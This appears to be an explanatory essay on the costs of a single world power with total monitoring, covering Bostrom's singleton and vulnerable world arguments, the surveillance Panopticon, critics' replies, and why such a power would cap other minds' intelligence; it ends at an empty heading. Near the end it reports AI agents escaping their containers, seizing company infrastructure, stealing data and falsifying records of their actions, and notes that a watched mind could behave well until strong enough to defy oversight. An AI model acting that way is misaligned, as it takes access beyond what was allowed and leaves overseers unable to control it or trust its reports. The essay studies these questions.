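# The costs of a single world power with total monitoring: central control against diversity and development

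## What a singleton with total monitoring would be

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The opposite is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers at the highest level, none able to overrule the rest. The present world is multipolar.

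Much of the interest in a singleton with total monitoring comes from the fear that continued invention will at some point let a handful of people devastate civilisation. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a claim of roughly this kind. If the fear is right, perhaps only a global authority able to watch everyone could stop such people. Critics often reply that this authority would become a tyranny. Even if it meant well and continued to, it would have to hold rivals back, it might have to limit how intelligent other minds could become, and it would have no neighbours whose success could reveal its mistakes. How serious these problems are depends a good deal on the kind of singleton, and the definition covers some unusual kinds.

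### Forms a singleton could take

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, could also be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also mentions a "transcending upload", a biological mind that is copied into a computer, becomes superintelligent through enhancement, and goes on to dominate the world.

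Other candidates have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, in which case Bostrom counts the values and the people who hold them together as the agency. A single moral code might also spread everywhere. If its followers must favour one another, then once enough people have joined, the rest lose by staying out and join out of self-interest. Bostrom adds that people must be able to monitor and enforce compliance, and that the code must prescribe enough for world society to act towards common goals. The topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. That may be too loose, because if everyone merely happens to agree, it is hard to say who would exercise the power to prevent threats if somebody stopped agreeing.

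A singleton therefore need not be a world government, and a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within its reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative, inefficient or given to micromanagement, as large human bureaucracies often are. It could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so quietly that people hardly noticed it in daily life, and it might even promote diversity if that served its goals. LessWrong's reference entry *Singleton* adds that diverse forms of organisation could exist, but only within strict limits, which is the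 most important qualification for estimating the costs.

In Bostrom's account, all these forms can solve global coordination problems, cases like an arms race in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. An objection to world bureaucracy doesn't apply to a singleton without one, but every singleton has to prevent an equal power from arising inside its domain, or it would no longer be a singleton.

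### Total monitoring, with and without a singleton

Total monitoring is continuous observation of everyone's actions, good enough to stop a forbidden act before anyone completes it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom sketched how it might work. Everybody would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the feed in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimated that if the system cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

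Total monitoring could exist without a singleton. Bostrom separates preventive policing, a state's ability to stop highly illegal acts on its own territory before they happen, from global governance, the ability to settle the most serious conflicts between states. If two hundred governments each watched their own citizens perfectly, they would still have a reason to attack each other when a new weapon favored whoever struck first. Better domestic control could even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the ability of modern states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

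A singleton could also leave most people unwatched. It could ban nuclear weapons, inspect the places capable of making them, and keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. Some harms build up slowly enough that punishment afterwards is sufficient. In Bostrom's scenario of a much worse global warming, for example, a few polluters can evade the rules without causing disaster. A singleton that consists of shared values would need little policing as long as people really shared them.

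Writers link singletons to total monitoring because a singleton, by definition, can prevent internal threats as well as external ones. To do that, it has to detect threats while they are still forming, and how closely it has to watch depends on how small a dangerous group can be. Satellites and tax records may be enough if overthrowing the singleton takes an army, but if one biologist with ordinary equipment could do it, the singleton has to watch even people who give no outward sign of being dangerous, which means nearly everybody. It cannot rely on the threat of punishment instead, because that would not deter what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. So a singleton does not always need total monitoring, but it comes closer to needing it as destructive technology gets cheaper.

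Monitoring also affects how long a singleton would last. Bostrom thought that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge. Cameras alone would not ensure the loyalty of the regime's own staff, but according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The result would be lock-in, meaning that nobody inside or outside the regime could change it or its values.

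In 2005 Bostrom expected that wider use of cryptography could make centrally controlled singletons harder to form. By 2019 he had a partial answer to this obstacle. A camera worn around the neck records what its wearer types and what appears on the screen, so the authorities don't need to break the encryption.

### What "benevolent" assumes

If we call a singleton benevolent, we assume that it aims at the good of those it governs, but people tend to assume much more when they use the word.

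A singleton with total monitoring would not necessarily govern competently. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill replied that good will would not be nearly enough. The despot would have to be "all-seeing", correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district. Failing that, he would have to pick out honest and able officials, and also the few people fit to supervise the others without being supervised themselves. Total monitoring would supply much of the information Mill had in mind, but not the judgement to use it.

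A competent singleton does not necessarily have good aims. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a "wise singleton" as one that is patient, alert to existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its prospects), internally coordinated and unopposed. None of these traits concerns its goals, so a singleton that is wise in this sense could still skillfully pursue something worthless.

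A power can also sincerely seek the good and be wrong about what it is. A well-meaning world government founded in 1700, with perfect enforcement, might have made slavery permanent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems that do not keep learning about a society's values may preserve the defects in their decision-making long into the future and so prevent further moral progress.

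Good aims may also fail to last. Mill thought the mild despotism of Augustus had prepared the Romans for the odious one of Tiberius by taking away the spirit they needed to rebel. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that ultimate power in one organisation sets off fierce competition for the top posts, which ruthless people often win. A machine with fixed goals would have no succession struggles, so this worry applies mainly to singletons with human office-holders. But fixed goals would also make any mistakes in them permanent. A designer would have to give up some protection against corruption to leave room for correction, and assuming the singleton is benevolent does not settle how much.

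### Four kinds of stagnation

Stagnation is a lasting halt or severe slowdown in development. It could affect technology, intellect, morals or expansion into space, and a singleton might stagnate in one of these while advancing quickly in another.

Selective restraint is milder than technological stagnation, in which new tools and methods stop arriving. Bostrom has long recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argues that strong policing together with global governance would make it safe to continue research even in a vulnerable world. On that view, a singleton could end up with more technology than a multipolar world where fear held back development.

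Intellectual stagnation concerns how capable minds become and how much people use them, and it can set in even while technology advances. Mill granted that a despotism might keep a class of scholars who pursue science for its applications. But he thought the public would have only a superficial knowledge of the larger practical questions, because few people take the trouble to think when their thinking will have no effect. A rule capping the capability of every mind except the ruling power would cause stagnation more directly, though Mill had no reason to consider such a rule.

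Moral stagnation means that values and people's concern for one another stop improving. It is probably the hardest of the four to notice from inside, since people use their society's existing values to judge those values.

Spatial stagnation means that civilisation stays where it is. A singleton has a motive to cause this, because an independent colony within reach would by definition end its supremacy. It must therefore either govern its colonies or prevent them. The stakes are large if one counts future lives. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* puts the resources that might ultimately be available through space colonisation at no less than about 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives. It also reports that a wise singleton would appear to need little capability to take over much of the accessible universe, and that current human intelligence would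 be enough. If so, a patient singleton could delay expansion for a long time and still get most of the benefit, while a permanent ban would lose nearly all of it.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not. His reasons were a historical trend, the chance that one agency would gain a decisive technological lead, and the chance that people would come to want a singleton as global dangers grew.

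The trend runs from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international bodies. Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured part of it from historical atlases. Taagepera used an "effective number" of states, N = A² / ΣAᵢ², where A is the total land area and Aᵢ is the area of each state, because a plain count would give Monaco the same weight as China. Four states holding 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land give N = 3.00, as if three equal states shared it. Over 5,000 years the effective number fell from close to a million to 24. With population in place of area, it fell from about a thousand to 15. Taagepera fitted exponential curves to both declines, which reach a single world state around the year 4000.

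The projected date is uncertain. Taagepera's model predicts that the population figure is the square root of the area figure, which fits the early numbers (a thousand is the square root of a million) but fits the recent ones much less well (the square root of 24 is about 5, not 15). Taagepera and Nemčok extended the curves again in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024) and got a single state around 3700 by area, around 5000 by population, and by 4600 on a combined estimate. They warned that projections are not predictions.

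Some of Taagepera's data are also awkward for the hypothesis. No empire has covered more than about a quarter of the world's dry land outside Antarctica. The median large state stayed above half its peak size for only 130 years, and that figure has not changed in five millennia. A singleton would have to be both larger and more durable than past states, but states have only grown larger. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* finds the same long movement towards a global state but argues that it has stalled for now, because no existing country is large enough to take over from a declining United States.

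A singleton could also arise without the trend, through one agency's decisive lead. Bostrom wrote that an agency far enough ahead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its advantage to stop others from catching up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen with AI. Whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) decides whose instructions it follows. If AI then speeds up its own improvement, the project soon controls superintelligence. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries and block competitors, which would make it a world government in practice, even if not formally. Forethought calls this speculative and notes that a state could seize a private company before it got that far, or other countries could threaten war or withhold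 the components needed to make chips.

According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the likelihood of such a lead depends largely on two times: the leader's head start, and the time its AI takes to double in capability by improving itself. If everybody doubles at the same rate once they begin, a head start of length L and a doubling time of d keep the leader ahead by a constant factor of 2^(L/d). With a six-month head start and a three-month doubling time, the factor is 4, which rivals might survive. With a doubling time of one week, it is about 67 million. The essay notes that training a successor model commonly took three to six months and that returns to further effort seemed to be diminishing. It leans weakly against a runaway lead, but acknowledges fundamental uncertainty. Its estimate could change quickly because it depends on how companies now train models.

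Bostrom's remaining reason is political. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and another catastrophe might win support for something stronger. But neither body ever had the power to overrule its strongest members, so they are precedents only for attempting to create a global authority. Bostrom also allowed that if a singleton's costs and risks outweighed its benefits, enlightened resistance might make one less likely. And because the hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually", no number of centuries without one could refute it. It seems fair to treat a singleton as a serious possibility, but not to predict one.

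### What can count as evidence

No singleton has ever existed, so nobody has measured the harm one would do. Philosophers can trace what follows from supreme power, but their premises about motives and institutions come from human societies and may not apply to a machine. Modelers can express the trade-off between safety and development exactly, but only by assuming values for the disputed quantities, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how much rivalry speeds up discovery. Researchers can run experiments on surveillance or group diversity, but only with small groups, for short periods, and with participants who afterwards return to a world with many alternatives.

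Past unified empires and surveillance states come closer to a singleton's scale, but even the largest empires left most of the world's land outside their borders. Foreign ideas could enter them, some of their people could leave, and stronger neighbours could defeat them. A singleton would have nothing outside it, so its errors might last longer than theirs did. It might also err less often, because those rulers could see only a fraction of what their subjects were doing.

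## Why total monitoring and central authority are proposed

Most of the case for a single world power is about safety. Independent powers may be unable to stop themselves from doing things that harm them all, and a government that cannot see what people are doing may be unable to stop one person from killing millions.

### Four problems that independent powers may not solve

In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom lists four problems that a world of independent powers might never solve: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution in a harmful direction.

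Arms races are the most familiar problem that a central authority is meant to solve, and they cost a great deal even when no war follows. Bostrom puts the world's spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War at well over 10 trillion dollars in 2018 money. He also reports an estimate, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though some prominent scholars think the risk was always very low. He argues that getting rid of most of the weapons would have cut the risk and saved the money. After decades of trying, the superpowers managed only limited disarmament, because nobody could enforce a treaty on them.

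Extreme inequality could follow if one state or group got far enough ahead in a technology such as superintelligence to take most of the world's resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then be a singleton. He proposes forming one beforehand, which could lead to a fairer division. That seems right, but the argument then depends heavily on who sets up the singleton and when.

Bostrom's account of the race into space relies on the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships to stars further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first ship to land there gets it. The colonists start with varied preferences, but the slower ones drop behind, and after long enough the front of the wave consists only of descendants of those who moved fastest.

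If colonies at the front could regularly leave more than one surviving successor each, some could trade part of that growth for speed, pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when each colony leaves one survivor on average, however many ships it launches. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary ships at the front are as effective as a million ships that are twice as penetrating. If one ordinary ship in a trillion gets through, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to their square root, one in a million. Nearly everything the front-runners build is lost between the stars, and Bostrom would rather see those resources go to something worthwhile.

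It isn't clear that a real race would go this way. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to work. If ships can cross between galaxies in one journey, there are fewer generations and less selection. Haste also matters less, because over a billion light years it is worth waiting a year to gain about a billionth of the speed of light. And if two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. The race might therefore end early with a single winner, which is closer to the inequality problem than to the wasted resources Hanson describes. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

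Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could solve the evolutionary problem. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines a world of uploads, minds running on computers, that can hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, choose their words and eventually make their decisions. Uploads that hand over more of this work get more done and make more copies of themselves. The result may be a rich and technically advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but selection has removed friendship, art and play because non-stop drudgery pays better. These changes could happen quickly, since a population of uploads might double in days.

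A single country could resist by taxing the outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their enjoyments. It would then be less productive than its neighbours, and selection would act between countries instead of within them. A singleton has no neighbours, so being less productive would not put it at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom says we have no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution will tend that way by default. He predicts neither scenario, so this part of the case depends on something nobody knows.

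### The urn and the vulnerable world

None of these problems obviously requires anyone to watch private citizens. That requirement comes mainly from the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

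The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

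- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom sorts the ways the world could become vulnerable into types. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes easy. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. No government could confiscate all the world's glass. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably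 survive, but if the same five could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

In Type 2a, a few powerful actors gain a reason to cause devastation. If missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect during the Cold War, whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and each side's fear that the other would strike first could have been enough to start a war.

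In Bostrom's Type 2b, a great many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harm adds up. His example is a planet where carbon dioxide has several times its actual warming effect, so that ordinary driving and farming raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C.

Type 0 is an accident, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Analysts put the chance of that disaster at almost zero, but they can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

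### Why Bostrom turns to policing and governance

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create effective global governance. He thinks the first two could help a little but not enough.

Halting all technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing only the dangerous branches makes more sense. For example, he would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth cheaper bombs. But if protection against some weapon turns out to be much harder to invent than the weapon, slowing its development only delays the danger.

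Trying to change people's motives would probably leave too many dangerous people. Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, which is a little over 8,000 people in a world of 8.3 billion. An extraordinarily successful programme of education or psychiatry might halve that number, but Bostrom says this would reduce the risk by only something like 5 or 10 per cent.

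Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and every order of magnitude is equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That gap is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities cover n orders, the chance of disaster falls by 0.301/n. This is about 10 percentage points for three orders, 7.5 for four and 5 for six. For example, with 8,000 willing attackers and a required number between one and a million, halving the attackers lowers the chance of disaster from about 65 per cent to about 60.

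This calculation depends heavily on the even spread. If experts somehow knew that the disaster would take 5,000 attackers, cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent it entirely. But it is hard to see how they could know this about a technology that nobody has invented yet.

Other familiar measures have similar gaps. Censorship does not stop a second scientist from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for a common material like glass. Bostrom therefore turns to policing and governance, and how much each would help depends on the type of vulnerability.

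| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction (Type 1) | Essential, and it must be almost perfect | Essential if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Reasons to strike first (Type 2a) | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Many small harms (Type 2b) | Usually unnecessary if the harm is visible and slow | Essential if some states leave the effort to others |
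| Accident (Type 0) | Little help | Some help, if it stops others from rushing ahead of a cautious developer |

The most important case for a singleton with total monitoring is probably the one that requires both. If a biological technology were so powerful that one release could kill billions, every state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to prevent any release. A well-run democracy that declined because its constitution protected privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters terrorists, except that the danger to others would be far larger. If one accepts the scenario, it is hard to deny that somebody must be able to overrule that democracy.

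Bostrom says less about accidents, and the case for central authority is weakest there. He imagines the Manhattan Project's leaders facing a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needing ten more years of study to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. A singleton would have no rival and could wait. But Bostrom defines a true Type 0 disaster as one that even well-coordinated people would cause, because they believed the benefits were worth the risk, and a singleton could make that mistake as easily as anyone else.

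### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom calls his system of neck tags the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. He deliberately gave the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". People could take it off in rooms and vehicles that had enough sensors of their own. Software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces until an investigation required them. Software and human supervisors would watch the officers. In one variant, a hundred random citizens view an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves attention.

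Bostrom thinks the cost of the system might fall to 140 dollars per person a year, which is not an estimate of what it would cost now. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to 1.16 trillion dollars. This is about 0.97 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly 120 trillion dollars), or about 0.55 per cent at purchasing power (roughly 210 trillion dollars), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. In 2019, 140 dollars per person came to about 1.2 per cent of output at market rates, so Bostrom's "less than 1 per cent" was true only at purchasing power. The same may hold today if the 140 dollars is adjusted for inflation. Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras and chips, which countries trade, and purchasing power for the wages of local officers.

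The world could afford total monitoring. Bostrom thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, along with the costs of policing, courts and prisons that go with them.

Identifying dangerous people may be harder than paying for the cameras. Suppose the software recognised all 8,000 or so members of the residual and wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000. It would accuse 830,000 innocent people, about a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public would probably support locking up innocent people at that ratio after the destruction of a few great cities. The Panopticon is gentler than imprisonment, since an officer can begin by asking the wearer what is going on, but officers would spend nearly all their time on innocent people.

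Bostrom also argues that the world could not safely wait for proof of danger. Building such a system would take years, while the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. As a compromise, he suggests building the capacity early and leaving most of it switched off, though he warns that a future tyrant could then use it.

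Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not conclude that anyone should build a system of total monitoring. The strength of that reason, he says, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other considerations could outweigh it, and he says almost nothing about them because he thinks people already know them well. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He and a co-author took the same position when they restated the argument in the magazine Aeon in 2021.

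The argument for total monitoring and central authority supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle the gravest international disputes, which is less than the word "panopticon" implies. Bostrom proposes starting with much smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

### Is destruction getting easier?

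Hanson, whose colonisation model Bostrom had used, was unconvinced. In the 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage, through means such as guns, germs and hacking, but that nobody had shown data with such a trend for any of these harms.

Hanson also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He cited Sandberg as well, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. A reader objected that thieves don't pay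 for a weapon's development, and that many Soviet weapons had been left unguarded after 1991.

This is decent evidence against a steady trend up to 2018, but the hypothesis does not require one, because a single discovery would be enough. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives reasons to think that such a discovery could come as a surprise. Admiral William Leahy, a weapons expert who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. At ordinary wholesale prices, electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs only around 50,000 dollars. The obstacles to cheap nuclear weapons are the materials and the method, and somebody might find a better method.

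Nielsen also sketches a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example makes it easier to believe that a civilisation could live for a long time beside a danger it had no way to suspect.

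This reply is weak because it would work equally well in a perfectly safe world. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He proposes a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He believed something like it for most of his life but now doubts it. He thinks people's training has a good deal to do with which hypothesis they find plausible, because physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly haven't.

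The strength of Bostrom's reason depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, so Hanson's more general worry seems to deserve more attention. Hanson fears that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. We can imagine unlikely catastrophes that only a world authority could prevent and others that only a world authority could cause, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other.

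### Could faster progress be safer?

Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, accepts for the sake of argument that the urn of possible inventions contains black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He replies that people should draw faster, because dangerous technologies often have antidotes. Strict surveillance of laboratories would protect against bioterrorism, but so would cheap and effective vaccines or better protective equipment. If every black ball has at least one antidote, a civilisation that had invented everything would be safe, and the only danger is that a black ball arrives before its antidote.

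On this basis Tabarrok recommends wide and fast progress. Wide progress means drawing many balls at once, which makes a danger and its antidote more likely to arrive together, though only slightly in a large urn. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls in random order, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes first or in the same handful is about 50.5 per cent. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, single draws would produce all ten antidotes before their black balls on average once in 1,024 attempts.

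The stronger part of the argument is about speed. If civilisation can survive for a while after a black ball appears, doubling the pace of all research would cut the wait for an antidote from forty years to twenty. That could matter a lot for a weapon that spreads slowly, but would hardly matter for a pathogen that somebody releases within a week of learning the recipe.

Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree about whether there are technologies that can counter the dangerous ones. Tabarrok assumes that a technologically mature civilisation is safe. Bostrom allows that destruction may keep its advantage over defence even at maturity, in which case developing technology faster would only bring the disaster sooner. Neither can show what technologies remain to be discovered.

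Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state might raise the risk. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, often of their own people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A benevolent singleton would by assumption not do this, but it would still have to stay ahead of everyone it governs. Tabarrok expects it to keep nuclear weapons, run a powerful AI on everyone's camera feeds, and search for further means of control while stopping others from looking for countermeasures. One could object that a power without equals has less need of new weapons than two superpowers do, but Tabarrok replies that some of the deadliest wars have been civil wars.

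Another objection is that an authority with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Bostrom calls the first-strike problem trivial under effective global governance, because the authority would forbid the attack. Tabarrok points out that governments can already fix many problems inside their own borders and often make them worse, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, because organised groups benefit while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Good intentions at the top would not remove those groups. This objection is strong against a world government with ministries but weaker against a machine that nobody can lobby.

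Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of a few technologies could help, citing the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons.

### Maps and decentralised defence

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a random draw. Because technologies depend on one another, he argues, researchers could map possible inventions as a tree, work out which branches are dangerous, and avoid developing them. The map wouldn't need every detail, just as a mechanic can repair a car without the full specification of every part, given a good idea of which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Ćirković suggests combining existing forecasting methods, such as expert surveys and patent analysis, into one ranking that allows for uncertainty.

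An obvious objection is that the space of technologies is too complicated to map. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such examples don't show that the mapping would succeed, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say it can't.

A successful map would itself be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create dangerous information, and a reliable guide to the ways of destroying civilisation would be among the most dangerous. Nielsen recounts that the bomb designer Ted Taylor once gave an interview describing the ingredients of a crude nuclear weapon in deliberately vague terms, and a physicist who read it worked out a design. Ćirković offers mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, partly because he thinks that tyranny produces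 people who would destroy civilisation. Mapping might let an authority watch a few laboratories instead of everybody, but the authority would still be needed to guard the map and enforce the closed areas.

Decentralised defence comes closer to doing so. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central power in charge of them. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. If protections such as vaccines and air filters keep an engineered disease from spreading far, the police no longer have to catch everyone who might release one.

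In the earlier example, halving the number of willing attackers shifted the odds by 0.301 of an order of magnitude. If better defences instead meant that it took a thousand times as many attackers to devastate civilisation, the shift would be three orders of magnitude. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance of disaster would fall from about 65 per cent to about 15 per cent. The factor of a thousand is invented, but the comparison suggests that improving defences may reduce the risk far more than reforming the attackers.

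Defence has two weaknesses. First, there may be no adequate protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear explosives, and protecting a weapon can increase the danger, since enough missiles in hardened silos could give their owner the means for a first strike. Second, markets supply too little defence, because much of the benefit of an air filter or a vaccine goes to people who didn't pay for it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom and Buterin both leave this second problem unsolved, and mentions taxes on dangerous technologies as a classic remedy. Ordinary governments can levy those taxes without a single world power, although they may compete to keep them low.

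If defences fall short, some monitoring may still be necessary. Nielsen asks whether anyone could design monitoring that is provably beneficial, with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic acts and preserve or improve other liberties. He is somewhat encouraged that people have designed surveillance so badly until now, usually with little outside oversight and no effective competition, because this leaves obvious things to improve. Under a singleton, though, the overseers and competitors would be subject to the power they were supposed to check.

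## Why such a power must hold back other intelligences

A singleton that watches everyone can prevent a forbidden act only if it understands what it sees. This is hard when the person or machine it is watching is cleverer than it is, so even a well-meaning singleton has a reason to impose an intelligence limit, a rule that no mind except the ruling power may exceed a set level of capability.

### From supremacy to a limit on minds

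Since a singleton has to prevent rivals, it would need to watch other intelligences as well as armies and weapons factories. A mind that is good enough at science, business and persuasion can acquire money, allies and weapons, so it is a potential rival even while it owns nothing.

Total monitoring would show what such a mind did, but not necessarily why. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster sees every move but may not realise that the opponent's game is lost until near the end. An overseer could similarly record a thousand harmless-looking purchases, experiments and messages and miss the plan that connects them. A mind that knows it is being watched can also behave well until it is strong enough to defy the overseer.

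Minds do not have to be superhuman to attempt this. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, recounts how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their digital containers in the spring of 2026. They took over part of the company's infrastructure and stole private information from Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. They knew that OpenAI would disapprove, and they found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. They were found out, but more capable agents might have hidden their actions better.

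An overseer can therefore reliably check minds only up to a level of ability that depends on its own. If a mind is above that level, the overseer can trust it, get better at checking, or forbid it. A singleton that trusts the wrong mind may permanently lose its supremacy and any chance of correcting the mistake. Unless its checking improves fast enough, it has to forbid the minds it can't check.

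This argument is plausible but not conclusive. A large material advantage can outweigh greater intelligence, as when a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks loses to a decent club player. A singleton that owned all the factories and computer chips might safely tolerate a cleverer mind with access to none of them, although it would then get little use out of that mind. Checking a result can also be far easier than producing it. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found, and if there were something like a proof of good intentions, a singleton would not need to limit other intelligences.

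A limit on each mind's intelligence might also be too weak. A million minds just below the limit could outdo the singleton if they worked together well. The singleton would then also have to restrict their numbers or their cooperation, which for human beings would mean restricting the size of companies and universities.

### What the limit would cover

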